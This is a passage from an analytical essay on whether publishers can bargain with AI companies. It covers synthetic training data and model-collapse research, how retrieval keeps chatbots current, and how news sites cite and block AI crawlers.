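*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared these methods by training more than 1,000 models. Rephrased text worked best when it made up about 30% of the training mixture, and the researchers saw no sign that it would harm models at foreseeable scales. Generated textbooks did worse, and models trained only on them were notably poorer at predicting text in many subjects, especially when the total amount of training text was small. Very large models did not necessarily write better training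 text than models of about 8 billion weights, so developers may be able to produce it fairly cheaply.

Rephrasing still depends on human writing, because a model needs a page to rewrite and about 70% of the text in the best mixtures was natural. But the pages can be old, so the method makes existing writing more useful without giving developers much reason to pay for new writing.

Synthetic text can be better than the model's usual output if something filters out the mistakes. This works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can run a program's tests or compare an answer with the known solution. The model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works through problems step by step. *AI in 2030* estimates that its reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made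 problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of practice, or roughly a hundred thousand for each human token.

When answers can't be checked mechanically, a developer can ask another model to judge them, with less confidence in the result. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a cautious version for teaching models to follow instructions. A model proposes many new instructions, the system selects a small share of them, and a stronger, verified source supplies the answers. The developer adds these examples to all those verified so far and trains again from the same original model, so that one round's faults don't carry over in the weights. The process starts with verified examples, which people may have written, but it doesn't need new human-written ones each round.

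AI models can produce plenty of text for training. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. Villalobos and colleagues point out that this comes to about 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. The value of such text for training depends on whether a model can learn anything new from it. A checker adds information by separating right answers from wrong ones. Without one, Epoch AI cautions, a model can produce only text that reflects what it has already learned, and some important abilities may lie outside that. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas similarly think that firms can partly replace data with computing power, but cannot replace the varied real-world material that covers unusual cases and new fields.

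### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous one's output and the results get steadily worse. Publishers like this argument because it seems to show that AI companies will always need new human writing.

When each model trains only on the previous model's writing, rare features of the language disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, on average one will contain the word, but there is about a 37% chance that none will. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model can learn the word. If the word survives, there is a similar chance of losing it in the next generation. After ten generations, about 84% of words this rare will have disappeared. Common words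 are unlikely to disappear, so the writing becomes more and more ordinary.

Real models also make their own mistakes. A model may be too simple to represent a pattern, or its training may not find the best weights, and the next model then learns the resulting error as fact. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output barely resembles the original text.

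The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each passage in turn and had it write the next one, until they had an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, had it write another, and repeated the process. The models' predictions of real Wikipedia text got worse over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, and the decline was minor.

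Most discussion of the study has focused on the jackrabbits, but the 10% matters more for bargaining. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) took the idea further by training successive small models on simple children's stories. In one series, each model's output replaced the previous training set, and performance got worse with every generation. In the other, the researchers added each model's output to all the earlier text, including the original stories, and performance stayed level or improved for every type and size of model. More text alone doesn't explain the difference, because performance also declined, though more slowly, when a growing quantity of synthetic text replaced the old text.

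They also proved a version of the result for a simple linear model. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error added by generation *i* shrinks roughly as 1/*i*², because the new data is a shrinking share of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations follow.

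OpenAI's models had written even the "original" children's stories in the experiment. The result shows that a fixed starting collection can stabilize later models, but the stories contained few of the rare facts and phrases that one would most expect those models to lose. In a parallel test with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

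Two of the same researchers, with two others, later reviewed the wider literature in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025). They found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some authors used the term for any worsening, others for error that grows without limit or for the loss of rare cases. The researchers conclude that the most alarming predictions assume that developers delete their old data after each generation, which developers have no reason to do. They do take the loss of rare cases seriously.

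Much of the recent work seems to conflict because papers define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small proportion can cause collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. These results are compatible because contaminated text can make extra data useless, so that a model stops improving, without making each generation worse than the last. A developer would care about both problems, but only a decline from one generation to the next would ruin its product.

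Two other studies help show what kind of human text prevents collapse. In *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), researchers trained a series of GPT-2 models, an early and fairly small OpenAI model. Models trained only on their predecessors' output collapsed. When each round included a fixed number of human documents that earlier rounds hadn't used, the models improved, even as the synthetic part grew. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, under a wide range of conditions, a model in a network of models that learn from one another collapses only if unreliable data can reach it through the network. A model can learn entirely from another's output and remain stable if the other model has a stable source.

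In the GPT-2 experiment, "fresh" documents were ones the models had not seen before, so they did not have to be newly written. A developer can get the same protection from essays written in 2015, and it probably has millions of them. Shumailov and colleagues note that text crawled before chatbots became common gives early developers a "first mover advantage". Model collapse is therefore a good reason for a company to preserve its old human text, but a much weaker reason to keep buying from the people who wrote it.

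The argument is stronger for people whose language is rare. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that small languages and dialects are especially vulnerable to the loss of rare cases. Automatic filters may add to this loss by mistaking unusual human writing for machine output and discarding it. A developer that wants to serve these speakers also has less existing writing to draw on.

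### Experts, users and open collections

Developers can also pay for the specific material they want. They hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems, solve them, or grade a model's attempts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the annual revenue of Mercor, a start-up that arranges such work, at $450 million. The publicly reported payments in the 73 data deals collected by Jia and colleagues total $677 million, some of it spread over several years. The comparison is rough, since the price of most of those deals is undisclosed and Mercor's revenue presumably includes the experts' pay. But it suggests that AI companies will spend heavily on human work that addresses a weakness in their models.

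This spending is evidence that AI companies still need people, but it is weak evidence that they need publications, because they are paying for experts' time. A physician who writes problems for an AI company has some leverage as long as few others can do the job, but the publisher of the journals her hospital subscribes to earns nothing extra from her work. Authors with rare expertise may do better as contractors than as copyright owners.

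Nobody could commission enough text for pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much text as Common Crawl holds, and that their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies therefore commission small amounts of text for particular skills and get most of their text elsewhere. In 2024, when that calculation was made, the leading laboratories spent far more on computing power than on data.

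AI companies can get some material from their own users. People who ask a chatbot for help reveal what they want to know, correct its errors and show by their next message whether an answer worked. Companies commonly obtain the right to train on this material through their terms of service, and users get a free or cheap product in return. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this an implicit exchange. It resembles licensing from millions of separate owners, each with almost no bargaining power. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of real people's interactions with models to become more valuable as machine-written text spreads, and AI companies already control many of those records.

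Social networks and messaging services hold even more text, perhaps a quadrillion tokens each. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would make the stock of human-written text last only about a year and a half longer. They doubt that any developer could use it all, because the text is private, often of poor quality, and divided among competing companies.

A developer that wants to avoid copyright disputes can train on text that anyone may use. In 2025 Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including government documents, scientific papers and computer code. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size that Meta released in 2023. The result shows that a developer could build models of that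 standard even if every owner who wanted payment refused to license their work, and that lowers the price owners can ask. It doesn't show that a company could build a leading model this way, because the Llama models were about two years old by then. The people who maintain open collections mostly receive nothing from AI companies, though they are arguably among the most useful suppliers.

### What new writing could still add

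An old collection of text lacks new facts, such as who won a recent mayoral election, which companies have failed, and which drugs recommended last year have since been withdrawn. A model can't learn these facts from repeated or rephrased old text. But a developer doesn't have to train the model on every new fact, since the product can look it up when someone asks. *AI in 2030* suggests that text available through search will matter less for training as models get better at using search tools. Current reporting may therefore be valuable mainly as a source that the product looks up when answering questions.

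Language changes too, though more slowly. People coin words, old words gain new meanings, and programmers adopt tools that didn't exist when the last model was trained. A model probably needs some recent text to understand what users are asking, or even to search for it sensibly. The amount is likely to be small, and for widely used languages almost any large forum or collection of ordinary web pages could supply it. Owners have a stronger bargaining position when a programming tool has a small community, because the useful discussion may all be in one place. Epoch AI gives coding assistants as an example of a product whose developers would value data on less common programming languages.

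The case for repeated purchases is most convincing in specialist fields. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists acute data shortages in medical text, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English. This agrees with the experiments in which medical websites and Norwegian newspapers improved models that lacked them. In narrower scientific applications, Epoch AI expects data to be crucial when a model can't learn the same thing from other material and when collecting it takes special knowledge or equipment.

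Scarcity alone would still produce only one sale. For a developer to come back, the field must also keep producing results that nobody could work out from the old ones, as clinical medicine does. A model can generate and check algebra problems, and a hired doctor can explain how to read a scan, but neither can supply the outcome of a drug trial before someone has run it. A publisher that is the only source of detailed trial reports can therefore sell new material every year, while one that publishes commentary on trials reported elsewhere is easier to replace.

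Finally, developers may pay to know that a person wrote something. As machine-written pages spread, new crawls become harder to sort, and software for detecting synthetic text is unreliable. *Context Collapse* lists filtering by origin as one remedy. A publisher with dated drafts and named authors could offer better assurance than a detector. The value of that assurance depends on how much harm unlabelled synthetic text does, and the accumulation experiments suggest that a developer with a large stock of human text can tolerate a lot of it. The assurance should be worth more in small languages, where there is little older human text and a few thousand bad machine translations could outweigh it. A publisher selling this assurance would also have to track where its own staff had used chatbots.

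## Freshness and what retrieval needs from publishers

Retrieval is the best argument for premise 2, that AI companies still need human writing after the first copy, because a product that answers questions about current events has to keep getting new text. This gives publishers leverage only if the new text has to come from them.

### How a model goes out of date

A model's weights stop changing when its training ends, and nothing in them marks which facts have since become outdated. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested a group of models whose latest training cutoff was 16 February 2026. One question, dated 8 August, was about PayPal's chief executive. PayPal had replaced Alex Chriss with Enrique Lores on 1 March, so a model relying on its training would probably still name Chriss, as confidently as it would have in January.

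Retraining is too slow to fix this. A large pretraining run takes weeks or months, and the developer then has to train the model to follow instructions and test it before release. Even if a company could do all this overnight, it would be too late for someone asking about an earthquake that happened an hour ago. New text also doesn't replace old text. The day after PayPal's announcement, the web held a few articles naming Lores and years of articles naming his predecessor.

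Retrieval fills the gap by looking up information when the user asks a question. The model first decides whether the question needs a search. In the Manhattan litigation, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks when MoMA, the New York art museum, opens today. That question becomes a query such as "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". The query goes to a search index, a stored catalogue of pages that a crawler has already visited, and the index returns titles, addresses and short extracts called snippets. The product may then fetch some of those pages, from the live site or from a copy it saved earlier. Finally, it selects the relevant passages and writes an answer from them.

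Retrieval can't use a page that isn't in the index. In *Confirmed*, Solis describes publishing a page without submitting it to any search engine and finding that ChatGPT couldn't locate it.

AI products often answer without opening any pages. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack* reports on 1,200 ChatGPT answers that RESONEO, a marketing consultancy, captured in July 2026. In the fast mode that free users got, 93% of answers opened no page, and the model worked from titles and snippets of about 200 characters. When ChatGPT did open a page, it kept a full copy and reused it for other users. RESONEO found the system changing from week to week, so these details may already be out of date. But OpenAI gave a similar account of its earlier system, telling the court that it had received only a search result with a short snippet in over 96% of the cases where news publishers accuse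 its browsing tool of copying their work.

### How much retrieval restores

Three experiments from 2026 compare models with and without search on events they could not have learned about in training. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tests models on major news events of November and December 2025, mostly with questions that require combining several articles, and allows each model up to five searches and five page visits. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests six chatbots on same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February. Walters and colleagues used facts that had changed since the models' training cutoff, such as a footballer's club or the wording of a drug label.

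| Experiment | Type of question | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, nine models | Short written answers about recent news | 3.5–21.5% | 27–84.5% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, US and Canadian stories | Five options, same-day news | 51–61% | 89–97% |
| Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | Written answers about changed facts | 23.3% | 93.5% |

The middle row makes models without search look better than they are, because guessing among five options gets 20% right. Models can also make good guesses about the news. Several that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly named the CIA as the agency behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock, apparently because it has a long history of covert operations abroad. The gain from search varies a lot. GPT-5.2 rose from 21.5% to 74% with the researchers' own search system and to 90% with OpenAI's.

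Search doesn't fix every error. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for a day, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) reports low accuracy on questions about the present moment, and that accuracy varies widely from day to day depending on whether the search results happen to display the answer. In the PayPal example, GPT-5.6 Luna did search, but it opened none of the 18 results it received. It confirmed that Chriss was still in charge, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

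Failures like this give full pages some value beyond the snippet. In a controlled comparison, Walters and colleagues found that answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the models opened no page, but only 1.3% of the time when they cited a page they had opened. Harder questions may explain part of that gap, but a second test supports the finding. One model accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers gave it the page.

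These experiments show that AI products need current text, but much of it can come from sources other than news publishers. Walters and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia, its sister database Wikidata, US drug labels and company filings. Governments and companies publish the labels and filings for free and generally want people to read them. Wikipedia's editors rely heavily on journalism, but an AI company can read Wikipedia without paying a newspaper.

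### How often users need something recent

There is no public data on the share of questions that need recent information, so the evidence is indirect. According to Tech Digest, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations for a working paper. They found that users were seeking information in 24% of conversations in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier, though many of those questions would have had the same answer ten years ago.

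How often ChatGPT searches is a closer measure. In a large US panel tracked by Semrush, a marketing-software company, ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024 (Goodwin, *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*). The share of queries that need recent information is probably lower, since ChatGPT also searches when a user asks for sources or when the model lacks confidence. Models sometimes fail to search when they should, but this seems less common. *Look It Up* (2025), as cited by Walters and colleagues, found that four models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that required it.

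AI companies also have considerable control over how much their products search. According to MediaPost, the share of ChatGPT sessions that used search ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the 17 months of Semrush's data, during which OpenAI released many new models and updates. Users' interest in current events presumably didn't change that much. RESONEO thinks cost explains why ChatGPT reserves page visits and purchased Google results mainly for paying users. If pages became more expensive, an AI company could search less often and accept somewhat worse answers, which limits what publishers can charge for each use.

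Much of the demand for search has little to do with news. cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (2026) tested 100 prompts in ten countries in August 2026 and found that ChatGPT searched the web for 86.5% of its responses to commercial prompts and 0.9% of its responses to informational ones. The test is small and cloro is a vendor in this field, but the gap is very wide. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT draws on merchant feeds for shopping questions and on services such as Yelp and TripAdvisor for local businesses. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that a small but growing share of the public gets news directly from chatbots. Suzgun and colleagues cite 2025 surveys that put weekly use at 7% of news consumers worldwide and 15% of those under 25.

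Estimates of journalism's share of the sources that AI products cite range from about a tenth to about a quarter. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 links from about 24,000 real conversations in spring 2025 and found that 9% led to news outlets. The share was roughly a fifth for OpenAI's models and 7% for Perplexity's. Muck Rack's *What is AI Reading?* (2025) analysed more than a million links and put journalism's share at just under 25%. *What is AI actually reading*, by NNA, a US association of community newspapers, reports that the share was 27% in Muck Rack's May 2026 update and has stayed between 20% and 30% in all of Muck Rack's studies.

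Muck Rack sells public-relations software, so it benefits if companies believe that press coverage influences chatbots. It also wrote its own prompts, many about shopping or particular brands, which could make journalism's share lower than it would be for questions about public affairs. The share rises when a question concerns current developments. MediaPost reports that in July 2025 it rose from 27% to 49% for questions implying recency, and in the 2026 update it was 46% for questions about industry trends.

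If ChatGPT searches the web for about a third of queries, and journalism makes up between 9% and 27% of the sources it cites, then journalism accounts for the equivalent of 3% to 9% of all queries. This crude calculation combines mismatched data and treats every citation as equally important, but it suggests that publishers contribute a small share of ChatGPT's answers overall and a much larger share of its answers about current events.

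### Fresh, original and exclusive

Arguments about current content often confuse three properties. Freshness is how recent a piece is compared with the events a user asks about. Originality means the publisher established the facts itself, perhaps by sending a reporter or testing a product. Exclusivity means nobody else can currently supply those facts.

Fresh content may give a publisher less leverage than content an AI company can't get elsewhere. Dozens of outlets carry tonight's election results. When a newspaper uncovers a bribery case, its rivals can report the finding within hours, since copyright protects the article's wording and not its facts. An AI company that can't reach a deal with one publisher can get either story from another. A magazine's three-year-old test of forty tents may be the only such test, so the magazine may have the most leverage of the three.

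An invented example shows how much exclusivity matters. Suppose an article's value to AI products halves every 24 hours as users lose interest in the story. If H is the time it takes for the value to halve and E is the time the facts stay exclusive, then

share of value that arises while the facts are exclusive = 1 − 2^(−E/H).

If rivals repeat the facts after two hours, the originator controls 1 − 2^(−2/24), or about 5.6% of the article's value. With 24 hours of exclusivity it controls half. Other kinds of content can have very different results, again with invented numbers:

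| Content | Value halves every | Facts stay exclusive for | Share the originator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoop that rivals quickly repeat | 24 hours | 2 hours | 5.6% |
| Scoop that rivals can't confirm for a day | 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% |
| Investigation | 7 days | 3 days | 26% |
| Live match data | 1 hour | 2 hours | 75% |
| Product test | 6 months | 1 year | 75% |

The share of an article's value that a publisher controls depends only on the ratio of E, how long it keeps the facts exclusive, to H, how long that value takes to halve. Two hours of exclusivity is therefore short for an ordinary scoop but long for live match data. Speed alone doesn't give a publisher much leverage, because it has to keep the facts exclusive for a full H to control half of the value.

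The originator would get half of the 5.6%, or 2.8%, under the Nash formula with an even split and no costs. Even that may be too high, because people rarely ask about a story before they have heard of it, and most hear of it after other outlets pick it up. But rivals' versions leave out quotations, documents and detail, so the original article keeps some extra value after the first two hours.

A small share can still provide lasting leverage if the publisher keeps breaking stories. Without a deal, the AI product would be two hours behind on each one. Most users of a general chatbot wouldn't notice, but a company selling an assistant to bond traders might pay a lot to avoid the delay.

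### When another source will do

The BBC offers an unusually direct test of whether other sources can replace a publisher, because it bars many AI crawlers and some chatbots almost never cite it. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited no BBC pages but correctly answered 90.4% of questions drawn from that day's BBC stories. GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and got 85% right. The researchers accepted any source that supported the answer, and the chatbots evidently found many such sources outside the BBC.

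The result probably overstates how easily AI companies could replace other publishers. The BBC covers many events that every large news organisation covers, the answer options helped the chatbots, and citations don't show every source a product used. But for major news, losing one broadcaster seems to make little difference to a chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they gathered coverage of major events from about 100 reputable outlets, along with articles that Wikipedia cited, and got an average of 5.3 relevant articles per event.

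Substitution worked less well for local stories. When the chatbots in the BBC study failed to find relevant material, the question often concerned a very local detail or a person few outlets had covered. Accuracy on stories from the BBC's Hindi service was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. Part of the gap came from the mix of topics, and the researchers may have widened it by using American servers. But the Hindi failures often involved village-level incidents and local administration, where a second report may not exist or may be hard to find.

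The owner of a missing source has leverage only if its absence hurts the AI company. A BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12% for what seemed to be the same share. The chatbots used the English figure. A user who hadn't read the Hindi article would have no reason to complain, so the AI company might not learn that anything was missing.

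Yang found that in 1,534 head-to-head comparisons where both answers cited news, the quality of the cited outlets had no significant association with which answer users preferred. This casts doubt on the Open Markets Institute's argument, which Price summarises, that publishers make AI answers more credible. The finding may apply less to doctors or lawyers, who bear the consequences of a wrong answer, so publishers that serve such professions are probably in a better position.

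### Content that stays exclusive longer

Anyone can summarise an investigation's main finding on the day it appears, but rivals can't easily check or extend it without the same documents and sources. The newspaper that published it will therefore probably have the next instalment first too. An AI company can get the headline elsewhere, but it may need the newspaper for a reliable account of the whole affair.

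Product tests usually stay exclusive longer. Another publisher can report which dishwasher won, but it would have to copy the full results or repeat the tests to tell a user with a small kitchen how the quietest narrow model did. The results stay useful as long as shops sell the machines, and they answer the kind of commercial question that ChatGPT searches for most. The main threat is an adequate substitute, such as customer reviews or a less careful test.

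In many towns, only one reporter attends the planning committee or the magistrates' court. That reporter's stories may have no substitute, but each one interests few people, so a local newspaper gains little leverage from them. A company that combined local reporting from hundreds of towns would have more, because at any moment some user would need part of it.

Data feeds such as live scores, share prices or hotel availability lose value quickly, but their owners can deliver them through a private connection instead of a public page. Some owners, such as stock exchanges, also control the source of the data. Others face competitors who can collect the same data themselves, for example by watching a match and recording the score.

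Expert forums hold solutions to odd problems, such as an error message that appears only with a particular printer and an old operating system. These solutions are often written down nowhere else, and members add new ones as products change. Search Engine Land notes that OpenAI has had real-time access to Reddit's data under a partnership since 2024. The platform has the bargaining power here, rather than its members.

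### Pages retrieved and pages used

ChatGPT typically retrieves many more pages than it cites. AirOps' *The Influence of Retrieval, Fan-out, and Google SERPs on ChatGPT Citations* tracked 15,000 questions, for which ChatGPT retrieved 548,534 pages and cited about 15% of them. On average, it retrieved roughly 37 pages per question and cited five or six. The share cited ranged from 11.3% for questions checking details of a product to 18.3% for questions about what products exist.

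AirOps sells services that help companies appear in AI answers, so it gains if they worry about missing out. Its questions were also all definitions, how-to queries, product comparisons and similar types, with no news category. Ahrefs, another vendor, found that ChatGPT cited about half of the pages it retrieved. The two companies evidently counted different things, and Ahrefs cautions that ChatGPT probably never opened some of the uncited pages. In RESONEO's data, ChatGPT cited 74% of the pages it opened but only 7% of those it retrieved without opening. ChatGPT therefore seems to reject most of the pages it doesn't cite based on their titles and snippets, before reading the articles.

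If an owner withdraws one page out of 37, the AI product will usually still have something to work from. It has many chances to find a substitute, but the other 36 pages may not contain the same facts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 different sources per answer, while Perplexity, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot averaged between seven and nine. These citations were concentrated on a minority of sites, so AI products don't treat all sources as interchangeable.

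Pachal (2026), a journalist who also advises media companies, argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the unused 85% is not worthless, because uncited pages still shape answers and a page the product skips for one question may be what it needs for the next. The operator of an application wants to pay only for what it uses to answer each question, which is the idea behind pay-per-use schemes. But whoever builds the index behind the application benefits from having as many pages as possible. That may be the AI company itself or a data broker such as Exa or Parallel, which crawl the web and sell access to what they collect.

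In RESONEO's data, ChatGPT retrieved papers from arXiv, a free archive of scientific preprints, more than 2,600 times but cited them ten times. It also retrieved Reddit threads far more often than it cited them, although OpenAI had considered Reddit's data valuable enough for a partnership. A content owner paid per citation would earn very little from this kind of use.

Pachal is right that the index has value beyond the pages cited today, but most of that value lies in the collection as a whole. Because the builder of an index can't predict the next question, it needs a very large collection but can't say in advance that it needs any particular publisher. His argument therefore supports paying publishers as a group better than it supports paying any one of them.

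Some publishers may also benefit if AI products search their sites first. RESONEO found that in August 2026, 58.1% of the queries ChatGPT ran for paying users at a high-effort setting were limited to a named website, up from 40.8% in late July. For free users in the fast mode, the figure was 3.5%. A site that ChatGPT searches by name is presumably harder to replace than one that merely appears in a list of results. But many of the named sites are official sources or companies' own pages, whose owners usually want to be found.

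### Archives

AI products often cite older pages. Muck Rack found that half of all citations were to pages more than 11 months old, and that only about 4% of ChatGPT's and Claude's were to pages from the past week. PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what's fueling AI search today* reports that in Muck Rack's May 2026 data, 57% of citations to journalism with a known date were less than a year old; the other 43% were older. Red Branch Media's *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another* puts the average age of a cited page at about a year and a half, and of a cited news page at about 200 days.

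Recency seems to help a page only modestly. In jc-aiwiki's summary of a second AirOps study, ChatGPT cited 32.8% of the pages that were one to three months old and 27.6% of those over five years old. These figures all come from marketing companies or summaries of their work, and they mostly concern questions about products. Still, they don't fit the idea that every article's value halves daily, which would leave less than 1% of it after a week. The 24-hour figure suits breaking news, but much of the journalism that AI products cite must lose value far more slowly.

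A product may have good reason to fetch an old article even if its model was trained on that article. The model retains the text only imperfectly, while the page supplies the exact figure or quotation and a link the user can check. Old articles also help explain new events. Someone who asks why a bridge closed today may want to know what inspectors said about it in 2019.

Because each old article attracts few questions, an archive's value comes from its size. Suppose an archive holds a million articles and AI products use each of them once a year, or about 2,700 uses a day in all. A scoop that gets 1,000 uses on its first day, and half as many on each day after that, gets about 2,000 in total. On these numbers, the archive gets more uses every day than the scoop ever does.

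An old article can be useful to AI companies without giving its publisher much leverage. The main facts in a well-known article have had years to spread into encyclopedias, books and other people's articles, and an AI company can use one retrieved copy for a long time. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT was still using some stored pages more than 90 days after fetching them. An archive is harder to replace when it contains information nobody has repeated, such as court reports from a town's only newspaper or decades of measurements from the same testing laboratory.

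OpenAI has its own reason to treat old and new articles as separate products. It told the Manhattan court that over 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before November 2015, when OpenAI was founded, and two-thirds before 1981. It argues that learning facts from such articles can't reduce demand for today's news. Old and new articles also give the Times different kinds of leverage in a negotiation. If the paper cut off its new reporting, ChatGPT would start missing exclusive stories the same day. Withdrawing the archive would deprive ChatGPT of some exact quotations and links, but the model would keep what it had learned from those articles in training.

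## Whether owners can withhold their content

The fourth premise, that an owner can withhold its content, is a matter of degree. A newspaper that wants to keep its future reporting from an AI company still has to show it to readers, and usually to the search engines that bring readers in. Excludability is economists' term for an owner's practical ability to stop others from using something without permission. For a web page, excludability depends on how well the website can tell people from machines and on how many copies of the page exist elsewhere.

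Blocking scrapers (people who copy pages by machine, often without permission) can be worthwhile even if some get through, because it makes unlicensed copying more expensive. Suppose an archive would add $100,000 to an AI company's profits, and a scraper could supply a usable copy for $10,000. A licence then saves the company only $10,000, and an even split under the Nash formula gives the owner $5,000, assuming that licensing costs the owner nothing. If better blocking raises the scraper's price to $60,000, the owner gets $30,000. Legal risk has a similar effect, since a company that expects to lose a lawsuit should add the likely damages to the cost of scraping.

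### Robots.txt, paywalls and network blocks

Most owners start with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 1994 proposal for a voluntary guideline. Owners can use the file to give different crawlers different instructions. For example, OpenAI gathers training text with a crawler called GPTBot and builds its search index with one called OAI-SearchBot, so a publisher can refuse GPTBot and still admit OAI-SearchBot.

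A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, and it covers only the site it sits on. A novelist can't edit the robots.txt of a bookshop that displays her first chapter, or of a blog that quotes it. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony's AI research arm, argue that nobody can opt out every copy of a work, or opt out of every AI system. Newer formats let owners give more detailed instructions. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, has one that distinguishes search, training and use in AI answers, and the Really Simple Licensing standard adds machine-readable licence terms. Crawlers can ignore these too, as Digiday's *Media Briefing* points out.

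To enforce a refusal, a website has to know which crawler is requesting its pages. Each request carries a name, but the crawler's operator chooses it. The large AI companies publish the network addresses their crawlers use, so a site can detect an impostor that calls itself GPTBot. This check doesn't work on a crawler that claims to be an ordinary browser. What counts as crawling is also disputed. Perplexity says the program that fetches a page when a user asks about it generally ignores robots.txt, because a person requested the visit.

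A paywall is a stronger barrier if the publisher's server withholds the text until a subscriber logs in. But many paywalls send the whole article to every visitor and rely on code in the browser to hide it, so a crawler that never runs the code can still get the full text. Publishers also often let search engines past the paywall so that people can find the articles. And subscribers can always copy what they have paid to read.

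In network-level blocking, a company such as Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors. It sees requests to many sites at once and can turn away visitors that behave like machines, however they identify themselves. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. An unnamed publishing executive told Digiday that the change caused a lot of discussion inside the major AI companies. Another thought those companies had the technical ability to get around any of the current barriers.

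Pachal reports that one trial account at the Financial Times tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, using 700,000 network addresses. That averages fewer than two articles per address, so limiting how many articles each address could open would have blocked almost none of the attempts. The newspaper had a much better chance of noticing the activity through the login, because the account was trying to open about 35 articles a second, which no human reader could do. But a publisher that requires a login for everything loses casual readers.

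Blocks can also help an owner that expects some crawlers to get through. Jacob Salamon of Trusted Media Brands, which publishes Reader's Digest, told Digiday that his company's barriers give it a little more leverage in licensing talks. If a court later rules for publishers, the barriers also let the company show that it had set a price and that a crawler avoided paying it.

### Who refuses and which crawlers comply

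*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), cited in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), found that in less than a year, robots.txt files put about 5% of the text in major collections such as C4, a widely used set of web pages, off limits to AI crawlers. Terms of service restricted nearly 45% of that text. Many owners had apparently objected in their terms of service, which crawlers don't read, but not in robots.txt, which crawlers are supposed to read.

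News publishers block AI crawlers far more often than other site owners do. When BuzzStream, a marketing-software company, checked 100 leading British and American news sites in late 2025, 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one that fetches pages for live answers. But news is a small part of the web. In the Swiss experiment described earlier, all the sites that had barred AI crawlers together supplied only 8% of the text. Even if every crawler obeyed these blocks, a developer would keep most of its general training text.

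Not every crawler obeys robots.txt. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), one of the studies Hutiri and colleagues rely on, followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days on a university's websites while the researchers changed the file's instructions. Bots were less likely to comply as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. This is a problem for owners, who might gain bargaining power by refusing crawlers outright but gain none by asking them to slow down.

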